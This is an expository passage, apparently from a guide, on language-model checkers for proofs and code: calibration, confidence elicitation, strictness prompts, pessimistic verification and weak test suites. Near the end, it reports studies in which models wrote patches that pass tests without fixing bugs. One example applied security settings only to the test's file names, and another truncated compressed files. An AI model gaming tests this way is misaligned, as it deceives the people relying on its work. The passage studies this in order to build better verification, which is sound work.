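| Three-way verdict | sound, flawed or unresolved | accept, repair or keep checking |

### What a bare verdict loses

For the mathematician drafting a paper, C_pass is 50 hours and C_alarm is 5. Suppose a checker calls a proof correct whenever its estimate of p is above 0.5, and it passes these two proofs.

| p | Verdict | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of rejecting |
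|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | correct | 0.5 hours | 4.95 hours |
| 0.75 | correct | 12.5 hours | 3.75 hours |

The mathematician should accept the first proof and reject the second, but the checker passes both. If it passes equal numbers of each kind, 87% of the passed proofs are sound, which is below the acceptance threshold of 91%. Someone who sees only the verdicts does best to reject all of these proofs, which loses an average of 4.35 hours per proof. Seeing the probabilities as well can cut that loss to about 2.1 hours.

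Telling the model how serious each kind of error is and letting it decide may not work. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the penalty for wrong answers to exam-style questions rose step by step. The models' stated confidence stayed as informative as before, but they failed to withhold doubtful answers. Asking for a probability and applying the threshold oneself is probably safer.

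### Calibration and sharpness

Applying a threshold requires scores that are both calibrated and sharp. Scores are calibrated if they match the frequency of correct items, so that nine in ten of the proofs scored 0.9 are sound. They are sharp if they are often close to 0 or 1, which makes the decision to accept or reject clear. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, point out that a checker that always reports the base rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular item.

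To measure calibration, one can take proofs that experts have already judged, group them by the checker's score, and compare each group's average score with the share of its proofs that are sound. The table shows this comparison for an invented checker and 100 proofs.

| Score | Proofs | Sound proofs | Share sound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
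| 0.20 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0 |

Weighting each gap by the group's share of the proofs gives 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.105. This figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE, and a perfectly calibrated checker has an ECE of zero. The harmful gap here is in the top group. The mathematician would accept those 50 proofs, expecting to lose 2.5 hours on each, but the true expected loss is 10 hours each, compared with 4 hours for rejecting them.

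ECE does not measure sharpness. Since 59 of the 100 proofs are sound, a checker that scored every proof 0.59 would have an ECE of zero. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) warns about this problem. The Brier score, which avoids it, is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a sound proof counts as 1 and a faulty one as 0, so lower is better. The checker in the table has a Brier score of 0.20, and the constant checker has 0.24. Researchers often report the proportional improvement over the constant checker, called the Brier skill score, which is about 0.17 here.

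A user with enough judged examples can correct the scores by replacing 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.60 with 0.50. This fixes the calibration, but scores that didn't separate correct work from incorrect work before the correction still won't afterward. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) applied two standard corrections to models' confidence in programs they had written. The Brier scores improved substantially, but the corrected confidence was barely better than always predicting the average pass rate.

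### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, but the score is often too high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. The ratings should add up to 100% because only one option can be right, but the average totals ranged from about 135% to 243% when the user had proposed the answer, and from 198% to 315% when the model had. An assistant's confidence in its own proof therefore deserves more skepticism than its confidence in a user's proof.

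However, *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a study of automated grading, found that stated confidence was better calibrated than the other methods tested.

A second method uses token probabilities. A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the prompt asks whether a proof is correct, a program can read off the probability of "true". But this is the probability that the model will write "true", and it can be close to 1 for a wrong proof that the model reliably misreads. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scorer for robot videos that works this way. Its probability tended to reach 1.0 almost immediately, even in runs that later failed. Token probabilities are also unavailable for some leading models.

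The third method is to run the checker repeatedly and use the fraction of passes as the score. If the checker passes the proof in eight out of ten runs, the score is 0.8. This measures how consistent the verdict is, but a checker can also make the same mistake consistently. The medical-image models, for example, mostly repeated their wrong answers when asked again.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the three methods using GPT-4.1 mini's answers to 50 difficult science questions. Agreement between runs had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for token probabilities. The sample is too small to say which method is best, and none was reliable enough to use alone. On 50 competition mathematics problems, most of which the model got wrong, it gave a readable confidence figure in only three cases, averaging 0.92.

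### How well calibrated recent models are

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of confidence on open research problems. In August 2026, the researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. The model then tried to settle them. After the researchers removed unclear and already solved problems, 87 remained.

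| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

The model's stated probabilities added up to about 54 solved problems, but it solved nine. The expected calibration error was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 0.5 for every problem. However, a solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or above and 5 of the other 70. The forecasts were useful for choosing which problems to try first but badly wrong as probabilities, although with only nine successes even the ranking is uncertain.

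These forecasts were made before any proof existed, and a finished proof gives a model more to judge. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) measured models' confidence in the proofs they wrote for 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science. An external verifier, not human experts, decided which proofs to accept. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 had a calibration error of 19.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol had one of 4.3%, measured with a variant of ECE that gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

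Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 2.0%, but the verifier accepted just 2.3% of its proofs. A model could get that error by giving every proof a confidence near 2%, so the figure doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.8 could pick out its few good proofs.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* tested models on filling gaps in short equational proofs, which a program can check exactly. Many models were poorly calibrated, mostly because they were overconfident, which made a fixed cutoff on stated confidence unreliable. All these results concern a model's confidence in its own work, so they are only indirect evidence about the scores it gives other people's proofs.

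### Continuous scores for choosing between attempts

Even a badly calibrated score can help to choose the best of several attempts. Kwok and colleagues gave a model two records of AI agents attempting the same task and asked it to score each. They then averaged all the possible scores, weighting each by its token probability, whereas an ordinary judge reports only the most probable score. If the model puts 60% on a score of 5 and 40% on a score of 4, their method gives 4.6 instead of 5.

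On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing computer commands, the ordinary judge gave equal scores in 26.7% of comparisons. The continuous score produced no ties and ranked the successful attempt higher 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.5% with the average of sixteen. One evaluation with the continuous score did about as well as the average of sixteen runs of the ordinary judge. Using the method to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised the share of tasks solved from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%.

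Kwok and colleagues also compared one pair of attempts 100 times. Both attempts produced a faster database query, but only the successful one included a proper check that the new query gave the same results as the old one.

| Scoring method | Successful attempt higher | Tie | Failed attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Continuous score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
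| Continuous score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

If the user must choose one attempt and breaks ties with a coin flip, the continuous score is better, because the single score leads to the right choice about 56 times in 100. If the user can ask for another check when the scores tie, the ties are useful. The single score was never higher for the failed attempt, while the continuous score with 20 levels was higher for it 23 times.

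Kwok and colleagues describe the finer scale as "better-calibrated", but their evidence is about ranking. Halving every score would ruin the calibration without changing the ranking. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the method with a newer model on 180 attempts. Of the scores, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55, and the highest was 0.625. A user who read the scores as probabilities and applied a threshold of 0.91 would have rejected every attempt.

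### Grades for proofs

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) describes ProofGrader, which grades proofs on the 0-to-7 scale of mathematical olympiads. It gives OpenAI's o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, runs the model five times and takes the median grade. On 435 AI-written proofs, its grades differed from the experts' by an average of 0.93 points.

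In a test of ProofGrader, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and different checkers tried to pick the best one. Experts gave ProofGrader's picks an average of 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for the picks of a checker that answered only "correct" or "incorrect". Always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62. A grader that gives scores can prefer a 7 to a 5 even when a yes-or-no checker would give both proofs the same verdict.

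The yes-or-no checker also had no marking scheme and did not combine several runs, so the difference is not all due to the scale. Ma and colleagues found that the marking scheme made a large difference to the graders. The chosen proofs averaged 4.14 out of 7, so many were still far from complete, and even the best attempt at a problem may not be good enough to accept.

A conference poster by Ma and colleagues gives an example in favour of grades. Experts gave 6 out of 7 to a nearly correct proof of a 2025 olympiad problem. The grader also gave it 6, treating the fault as a slip in arithmetic, while the yes-or-no checker rejected it for an incorrect inequality and a false auxiliary claim. The grade is more helpful to an author who wants to repair the proof.

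### The case for yes or no

A reader who wants to build on a theorem needs a complete proof, and partial credit can hide the lack of one. The marking scheme that Ma and colleagues print for a 2025 US olympiad problem allows up to 5 points out of 7 for a proof whose key lemma is flawed. Such a proof may contain most of the right ideas, but it doesn't prove the theorem.

A grade measures how much of a good solution is present, not the probability that the proof is correct. A proof graded 5 out of 7 scores about 0.71, but if it relies on a plainly false lemma, the probability that it is sound is close to zero. Averaging makes the two harder to tell apart, because an average grade of 3.5 could describe a proof that is certainly half finished or one that is equally likely to deserve 7 or 0. Kwok and colleagues' scores have the same ambiguity, because the middle of their scale stands for "borderline".

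Models also give partial credit poorly. *RefGrader* (2025) found that a model grading in a single pass tended to overrate proofs that deserved 0 to 3 points, although it separated good proofs from bad ones well at a cutoff of 5. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), small models with a marking scheme gave credit for later steps without accounting for an earlier fatal flaw. Larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, took the flaw into account when grading the steps that depended on it. Even ProofGrader sometimes marked fatal errors as minor gaps in justification.

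Yes-or-no questions don't eliminate leniency. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that lenient models kept accepting faulty university-level proofs even when the prompt demanded a strict pass or fail. The models often noted a serious flaw in their written comments, then passed the proof anyway. Reading the comments before accepting the work is therefore worthwhile, whatever form the verdict takes.

Uncalibrated probabilities can mislead, because a figure such as 0.97 looks like a measurement even if nobody has tested it. A yes-or-no checker with known error rates may be safer, since Bayes' rule then gives the overall probability that work it passes is sound, without any estimate from the model. Grades can be turned into probabilities in a similar way, by counting how many proofs with a grade of 6, for example, turn out to be sound.

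### When the answer is "unresolved"

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is balanced or that the checker found almost no evidence. A verdict of "unresolved" with a reason is more useful, because the user knows what to check next. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that failing to find a formal proof of an answer is not evidence that the answer is false.

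Sun's step-by-step checker rejects any proof with steps still open. It rejected a proof about a group that specialists assume to be linear, then accepted it once Sun supplied the problem's original conditions and a reference solution. If the checker had instead marked the group's linearity as unresolved, a specialist could have answered the question at once.

A checker could avoid every error by calling everything unresolved, so its designers should report the share of items it settles, along with f (now the share of faulty items it calls sound) and a (the share of sound items it calls flawed). *Trust but Verify* (2026), which describes a checker that can accept, challenge or reject an answer, likewise considers both accuracy on accepted answers and how many answers the checker accepts.

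Sun, Chen and colleagues built Agent-as-a-Verifier, a system that attaches evidence to each verdict. One model instance lists what the task requires without seeing the solution, so that it can't narrow the requirements to fit that solution. Other instances design checks, run them and review the results. An ordinary program then combines the results into one of five verdicts, from "verified" to "refuted". A check that crashes never counts as a pass, and only conclusive evidence can refute a solution.

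This system ranked a successful attempt first on 30 of 36 Terminal-Bench tasks that had both successful and failed attempts. Kwok and colleagues' method did so on 24 with the same model, and on about 28 in its best published version. A tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had succeeded, which may favour a scale with only five levels.

A "verified" verdict still did not guarantee that an attempt was correct. In two of the six failures, the system verified a faulty attempt. In two others, it refuted the only successful attempt because it read the task too literally. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks. When an agent used the system during its work, the task took about ten times as long.

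### What to write after a pass

A verdict of "correct" means that every step holds, which is a much stronger claim than "no error found in these checks", since the latter remains true if someone finds a fault elsewhere. A polished proof can obscure this difference. In the one problem that *Theorist Toolbox* worked through with three methods, the most finished-looking result had received the least checking, while the roughest-looking one had its unproved claims marked.

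A good report names what the checker examined, what it did not, and which step is weakest. Suppose the author of the ten-step proof has repaired step seven, and step nine relies on a published theorem. A useful report might read:

> I found no error in steps 1 to 8 or step 10, each of which I derived again from the steps before it. Step 7 now handles x = y separately. Step 9 is unresolved because I couldn't access the source to check the exact conditions of the theorem it cites. It is also the weakest step, since it applies the theorem to a function that is bounded but may not be continuous. If the theorem requires continuity, the proof fails.

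A specialist can now look up one theorem instead of rereading ten steps. For the working-day program, the assistant might similarly report that it found no errors on twenty pairs of dates in March but did not test ranges containing 29 February.

A model writes the list of checks and may include some that it never ran. The list is more trustworthy if the user can repeat the checks, so Agent-as-a-Verifier saves their input and output. In one case, it refuted an eigenvalue and eigenvector program that had passed all of the benchmark's tests. The saved evidence included a two-by-two matrix for which the program returned a wrong eigenvector, so anyone could check the verdict by running the program on that matrix.

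## Making a model checker stricter

A team whose checker passes too many faulty proofs can prompt it to be more critical, or run it several times and count the objections. Either change usually lowers the false-pass rate and raises the false-alarm rate, as the stricter code-review prompts did. The tradeoff can be worthwhile, but it doesn't mean the checker has become better at telling sound work from faulty work.

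### Telling a trade from a gain

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how an observer picks out signals from noise, separates the two effects. It treats the checker as if it gave each item a suspicion score and objected whenever the score exceeded a cutoff. A discerning checker gives faulty items much higher scores than sound ones. A strict checker has a low cutoff. The theory estimates both from the two error rates:

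d′ = z(1 − f) − z(a)

c = −½[z(1 − f) + z(a)]

Here d′ measures discernment and c measures leniency, so a stricter checker has a lower c. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to models that refuse unsafe requests and finds that system prompts mainly shift the cutoff.

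Suppose a team tries three new prompts on a checker that errs one time in ten in each direction.

| Prompt | f | a | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.56 |
| Prompt A | 0.02 | 0.30 | 2.58 |
| Prompt B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 2.17 |
| Prompt C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.93 |

Prompt A reduces false passes but adds false alarms, Prompt B does more harm than good, and Prompt C improves the checker overall. Prompt A may still suit a team worried about false passes, because a pass under it multiplies the odds that an item is sound by 35 instead of 9.

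The formula for d′ assumes that the scores of sound and faulty items follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true. It is safer to hold *a* fixed and check whether *f* falls. Either way, the team needs both sound and faulty test items.

### Stricter instructions

Mahdavi and colleagues gave one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the same 204 competition proofs with three different prompts, and took the majority of five verdicts on each proof. In the general prompt, they asked the model to review each step. In the moderate prompt, they told it to accept a proof worth at least 5 points out of 7. In the strict prompt, they described a meticulous olympiad grader who accepts a proof only if every step is rigorously justified.

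| Prompt | Precision of passes | Sound proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18% | 99.9% |
| Moderate | 23% | nearly 100% |
| Strict | 58% | 87% |

For every 100 sound proofs in the set, the model passed about 447 faulty ones with the general prompt and 64 with the strict one. If sound proofs are rare and experts have to read whatever passes, the strict prompt may be worth using even though it loses 13% of the sound proofs.

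The strict prompt improved precision much less on a second test. Mahdavi and colleagues took 19 hard problems with numerical answers and collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. Because the set is balanced, we can calculate f and a from their figures. The last two rows of the table show the model after training that rewarded it for agreeing with human verdicts on about 3,000 other proofs.

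| Prompt | Precision of passes | f | a | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 58% | 54% | 25% | 0.58 |
| Moderate | 60% | 44% | 33% | 0.60 |
| Strict | 65% | 8% | 84% | 0.36 |
| Moderate, after training | 63% | 10% | 83% | 0.32 |
| Strict, after training | 66% | 12% | 77% | 0.45 |

With the strict prompt, the model passed far fewer wrong answers but also far fewer right ones. The values of a are somewhat too high, because a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning and deserve rejection. Even so, if the strict prompt had made the model more discerning, the precision of its passes should have been clearly higher. The differences in precision are only about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

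Training made the model much less dependent on the prompt. On the 204 proofs, the precision of passes was 23% with the moderate prompt and 58% with the strict one before training, and 54% and 50% after. Precision on the numerical problems hardly changed. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model learned to detect missing justifications and set its cutoff better, but did not get better at judging the mathematics.

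Results on a third set, of 429 competition proofs, fit that explanation. The strict prompt lowered f from about 48% to 5% and raised a from 13% to 44%, which increases d′ from 1.1 to 1.8. The prompt therefore helped the model predict the marks of human graders, who penalise missing justifications, even though it didn't help with wrong answers.

A prompt that suits one model may be far too strict for another. With the same strict prompt, GPT-OSS-120B rejected 55% of the sound proofs among the 204 and 98% of the solutions with correct numerical answers.

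More capable models may also benefit more from being told to be critical. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried such a prompt on two models of different sizes. The figures below are for problems from MATH, a set of competition questions.

| Model | Prompt | Faulty solutions in which it found the first wrong step | Sound solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
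| Qwen3-1.7B | basic | 14.5% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | more critical | 18.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | basic | 58.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | more critical | 66.8% | 85.0% |

The small model mostly became more likely to report errors, while the larger one produced fewer false passes and fewer false alarms. But the critical prompts did not transfer well between benchmarks.

Zhou and colleagues also changed strictness without changing the prompt. They added a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state at each paragraph break in its review. Shifting the state in one direction cut missed errors by up to a third, and shifting it in the other cut false alarms by up to 57%. When they applied the same shift to every solution, reducing one kind of error again increased the other. They then trained a small separate predictor to estimate whether each solution was sound, and used its estimate to choose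 the direction. With the predictor, a checker called FARE-20B found the first wrong step in 37% of faulty olympiad solutions, up from 29%, and passed 81% of sound ones, up from 76%.

Strictness can also change unintentionally. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had each of three models check solutions after a conversation in which it had already checked and repaired a different one. The false alarm rate was 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than after an unrelated conversation of similar length. It fell for all three models and all five wordings of the request, but rose for one of two other models that the researchers had screened out beforehand.

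With an earlier conversation in place, Ministral-3-14B's false-alarm rate a fell from 69.1% to 62.6%, and its false-pass rate f rose from 3.1% to 4.3%. The model became more lenient, but its ability to tell correct work from flawed work barely changed (d′ went from 1.37 to 1.40). A team should therefore measure f and a in the same kind of conversation that it will use in practice.

### Counting objections from several runs

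A team that runs its checker several times on one proof has to decide how many objections are enough to reject it. A majority vote requires more than half of the runs to object. Pessimistic verification, the subject of the ICML 2026 paper *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, requires only one. It has three forms:

- The simple form checks the whole proof several times.
- The vertical form divides the proof into parts and checks each one, with the full proof still in view.
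- The progressive form checks the whole proof first, then smaller and smaller parts. It can stop at the first flaw, which saves work on proofs with obvious errors.

If the runs of the simple form were independent, a faulty proof would have to get past all k of them, so the false-pass rate would be f^k. A sound proof would pass only if no run objected, so the false-alarm rate would be 1 − (1 − a)^k. With f = 0.30, a = 0.05 and three runs, the false-pass rate would be 0.027 and the false-alarm rate would be 0.143.

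But runs of the same model tend to miss the same faults. Suppose 15% of faulty proofs pass every run, and a single run misses about 18% of the rest, so f is 0.30 for one run. After three runs, f is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.18³, or about 0.155. For this case, the last column of the table shows how much a pass multiplies the odds that a proof is sound.

| Runs | f if runs are independent | f if 15% fool every run | a if runs are independent | Effect of a pass on the odds |
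|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | × 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.155 | 0.143 | × 5.5 |
| 12 | under 0.000001 | 0.150 | 0.46 | × 3.6 |

Going from three runs to twelve barely lowers the false pass rate f but triples the false alarm rate a, so a pass becomes weaker evidence. In practice, false alarms probably recur on the same proofs too, so a would rise more slowly. Wrong proofs that pass every run are a particular concern in training, because a generator trained against a checker may learn to produce them.

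*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* reports the effect as a balanced F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of 1 − f and 1 − a.

| Checker | Method | Balanced F1 | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | one run | 0.78 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | simple, 12 runs | 0.87 | $0.071 |
| GPT-5-mini | progressive | 0.85 | $0.014 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | one run | 0.52 | $0.001 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | simple, 12 runs | 0.77 | $0.018 |
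| Qwen3-30B-A3B | progressive | 0.79 | $0.005 |

The progressive form did about as well as twelve full runs for less than a third of the cost. GPT-5-mini's score of 0.87 also means that it rejected at most 23% of sound proofs. If its false alarms had been independent across runs, a single run would have rejected at most about 2% of sound proofs. So either it rarely objected to sound proofs or its false alarms recurred on the same ones.

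A higher balanced F1 doesn't prove that the checker got better at telling correct work from incorrect work. A checker with f = 0.35 and a = 0.03 scores 0.78, and one with f = 0.13 and a = 0.13 scores 0.87, yet both have a d′ of about 2.25. Making a lenient checker's cutoff stricter could therefore account for all of GPT-5-mini's improvement. A stricter cutoff is still useful to someone who wants fewer false passes.

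Majority voting makes a lenient checker more lenient. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of noticing the flaw in a proof. A majority of five runs will object only 16% of the time, but at least one will object 83% of the time. Voting makes the checker's usual verdict more consistent, and a lenient checker usually passes a subtly faulty proof. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker checkers mark nearly every step correct, so a vote among their runs mostly repeats the same pass.

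Zhou and colleagues compared single runs of Qwen3-8B with majority votes over eight runs on the olympiad solutions. Voting raised the share of sound solutions that the model passed from 78.6% to 92.1%, but it raised the share of faulty solutions in which the model found the first wrong step only from 18.0% to 18.8%. Majority voting therefore works well against false alarms that vary from run to run, but does little to reduce false passes.

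Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that at least one run often found the mistake. They had the model compare its own reviews and pick the best one instead of counting votes. For GPT-OSS-120B on the 204 proofs, this raised the precision of passes from 46% to 54% and lowered the share of sound proofs passed from 99% to 91%. Precision on the numerical problems also rose, from 86% to 90%, which suggests the model became somewhat better at telling correct work from flawed work.

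Stricter checking can also help a generator that revises its work after each objection. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 out of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad without a checker, 17 with the simple form and 22 with the progressive form. On one problem, though, its score fell from 6 points to 4 with either form. The test had only six problems, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

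### When the human label is wrong

Tests count an objection as a false alarm if human graders accepted the proof. The pessimistic verification paper found that most such objections from strong models identified real errors that the graders had missed, but 18 of 20 from a small model were nonsense. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found much the same for Ministral-3-14B. Of 50 apparent false alarms, 41 were wrong, eight were defensible but overly strict, and only one pointed to a suspected mistake by the graders.

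Mistaken labels lower the scores of good checkers most. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that human graders were right about 90% of the time on one large set of proofs. If a tenth of the proofs that graders accept are faulty, a perfect checker will appear to have a false-alarm rate of 10%, while a lenient checker that misses the same faults as the graders will appear to have a lower one.

The researchers had an interest in their strict method being right, and they concentrated on proofs that the checker had rejected. Proofs that both the graders and the checker accepted may also contain errors, and finding those would raise the measured f. A team that tests a strong checker should have an expert reread the disputed proofs, ideally without knowing which verdict came from the graders. The expert should also reread a sample of the undisputed proofs.

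### Proposing errors and confirming them separately

Nie and colleagues point out that choosing a threshold or a voting rule only picks a point on the checker's existing trade-off curve between false passes and false alarms. Extra votes locate that point more accurately, but the benefit levels off. They designed their system, OSVerify, to achieve a better curve by splitting the work in two.

In OSVerify, a proposer first looks for possible errors in the whole proof, then in its halves and quarters, always with the full text available. It can flag too many errors because a validator then considers each one separately and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. Nie and colleagues ask the validator 16 times about each proposed error, and OSVerify rejects the proof if the share of "serious" verdicts on any one error reaches a threshold. The idea is that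 judging a specific objection is easier than finding it.

In a comparison of OSVerify with 16 ordinary votes, each method's threshold was set so that it rejected no more than 5% of sound proofs. Both methods used GPT-5-mini.

| Proofs | f with voting | f with OSVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 42% | 17% |
| Olympiads (Pandit and colleagues) | 17% | 14% |
| First Proof research problems | 57% | 40% |

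Both methods had the same limit on false alarms, so OSVerify did not lower f by being allowed more of them. With GPT-OSS-120B on the research problems, OSVerify also caught more faulty proofs than voting at every computing budget tested, so the improvement did not come only from extra computation. However, the researchers chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used for the test, so a team that sets a threshold in advance may do somewhat worse. Even with OSVerify, GPT-5-mini passed two-fifths of the faulty research proofs.

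### Making a pass account for what the proof needs

Because finding no errors proves little, *Proof Verification Is Obligation Coverage* proposes that a checker should have to earn each pass by listing what the proof must establish and confirming every item. Its system, OC-PVerify, works in four stages:

1. It lists the proof's riskiest obligations, such as the conditions of a cited theorem or the need to cover every case.
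2. It checks them and rejects the proof at the first serious failure.
3. It confirms that the reported flaw concerns something the proof really says, which guards against false alarms.
4. It can then look for serious obligations that the list left out.

*FaithSieve* (2026) shows what such a list can contain. Its system sorts each move in a proof by type. If the proof splits into cases, the cases must cover every possibility. If it introduces a particular object, that object must exist and have the stated properties. If it replaces the goal with a simpler one, proving the simpler one must be enough. The checker also can't use a newly introduced fact as a premise until it has checked that fact.

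Step seven of the ten-step proof from the beginning cancels x − y, so the proof must show that x and y differ or treat x = y separately. A checker that reads the step as ordinary algebra may pass it, but one that has to fill in a line for "x − y is not zero" will find no justification in the proof. For the working-day program, the list might include date ranges that cross 29 February, start and end on the same day, or end before they start.

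The measured benefit is still uncertain. On the first 50 proofs of a test set, OC-PVerify raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, a difference of only four proofs. In a separate audit it accepted no faulty proofs, but it had a marking scheme, which someone checking a new result would not have. On a run of 300 proofs, progressive pessimistic verification remained the most accurate method, at 90%.

A long list can also cause false alarms if the checker treats every item as essential. In Sun and colleagues' system for checking agents' work, each item is marked "must" or "should", and acceptance depends only on the "must" items. For a program, handling 29 February correctly would be a "must", while a clearer error message might be a "should".

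Like a good report after a pass, the list shows a human reviewer what the checker considered. But if the list omits a necessary condition and the reviewer doesn't notice, the proof can satisfy every item and still be wrong.

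## Combining model judgement with tests

A passing test shows only that the program gives the expected result on that test's input. When a test fails, the program's result differs from the expected one. Usually the program is wrong, but the expected result can also be wrong.

Suppose a test of the working-day program expects three days from Monday 28 February to Wednesday 1 March 2028. A program that forgets the leap day returns two, but so does a correct program if its specification, the exact statement of what it must do, says not to count the last day. The failure reveals a fault only if the specification includes both end dates.

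A test suite can pass faulty programs when it covers too little, and it can reject sound ones when it checks for something the specification doesn't require.

### Tests that miss faults

Adding tests often overturns earlier passes. Among the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) gave HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, 80 times as many tests. Models' pass rates fell by up to 19–29%.

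Most of the recent evidence comes from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks based on real bug reports and change requests in open-source projects. A model reads the report and writes a patch, which is a change to the project's code. The patch is then run against hidden tests to see whether it passes. The developers' own solution is the reference patch. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that engineers judged fair in a 2024 screening.

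*UTBoost* (2025) found that 26 of those 500 tasks had too few tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests designed to catch deliberately broken versions of the reference patch. These tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 patches that had passed. Some of these rejections may be false alarms. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS researchers found that in 53 tasks, their first set of new tests depended on quirks of the reference patch. They corrected or removed those tests before the main evaluation.

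*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) required stronger evidence to overturn a pass. A new test counted only if it checked something the task description required, the reference patch passed it and the model's patch failed it. A second model also reviewed each test against the description. By this standard, 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches from leading models (34%) were faulty. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on its harder successor SWE-bench Pro, and 43.5% on DeepSWE, although DeepSWE's designers had written its tests from scratch to avoid weak ones. One patch that was supposed to make a compressed file smaller just cut off the end, which corrupted the file but passed a test that compared only lengths.

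The gap between 20% and 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified exists partly because the patches came from different models. Yao and colleagues also took more care to exclude tests that go beyond the description, so SWE-ABS may have rejected more patches that were sound.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to write patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference on 22% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 58%. The rate therefore depends on the model writing the patches as well as on the tests. One patch for Django, a web framework, applied the required security settings only to the exact file names used in the test. Gupta and Joshi quote a rate of 28.5% from an earlier version of the paper.

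A patch that behaves differently from the reference isn't always wrong. On inputs described in the bug report, patches differed from the reference on only 8% of tasks for the older model and 22% for the newer one. Rajan also examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and become training data for a coding agent, all worded differently from the reference. On an input described in the task, 19% gave a different answer from the reference. A model that reviewed the differences judged 6.9% of the patches wrong and most of the other differences harmless.

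### Tests that reject sound code

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the tasks and checked for features missing from the description in 18.8%.

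For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. A correct patch that uses another name fails immediately. In another task, the developers' original change fixed three bugs, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

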